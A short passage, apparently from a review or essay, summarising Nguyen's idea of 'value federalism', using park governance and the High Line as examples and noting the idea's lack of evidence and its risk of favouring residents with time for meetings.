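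Nguyen proposes setting different values at different scales, as a federal country does with laws. He calls this value federalism. Cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates need precise targets that everyone shares. For a park, a national body might set the standard for playground safety, while the people who live nearby decide whether the grass by the pond is for football or for sitting. Nguyen offers no evidence on how well this works. The High Line's salsa evenings, which a resident suggested, are a small example of local choice working well, but local control can also favour the neighbours who have time to attend meetings.
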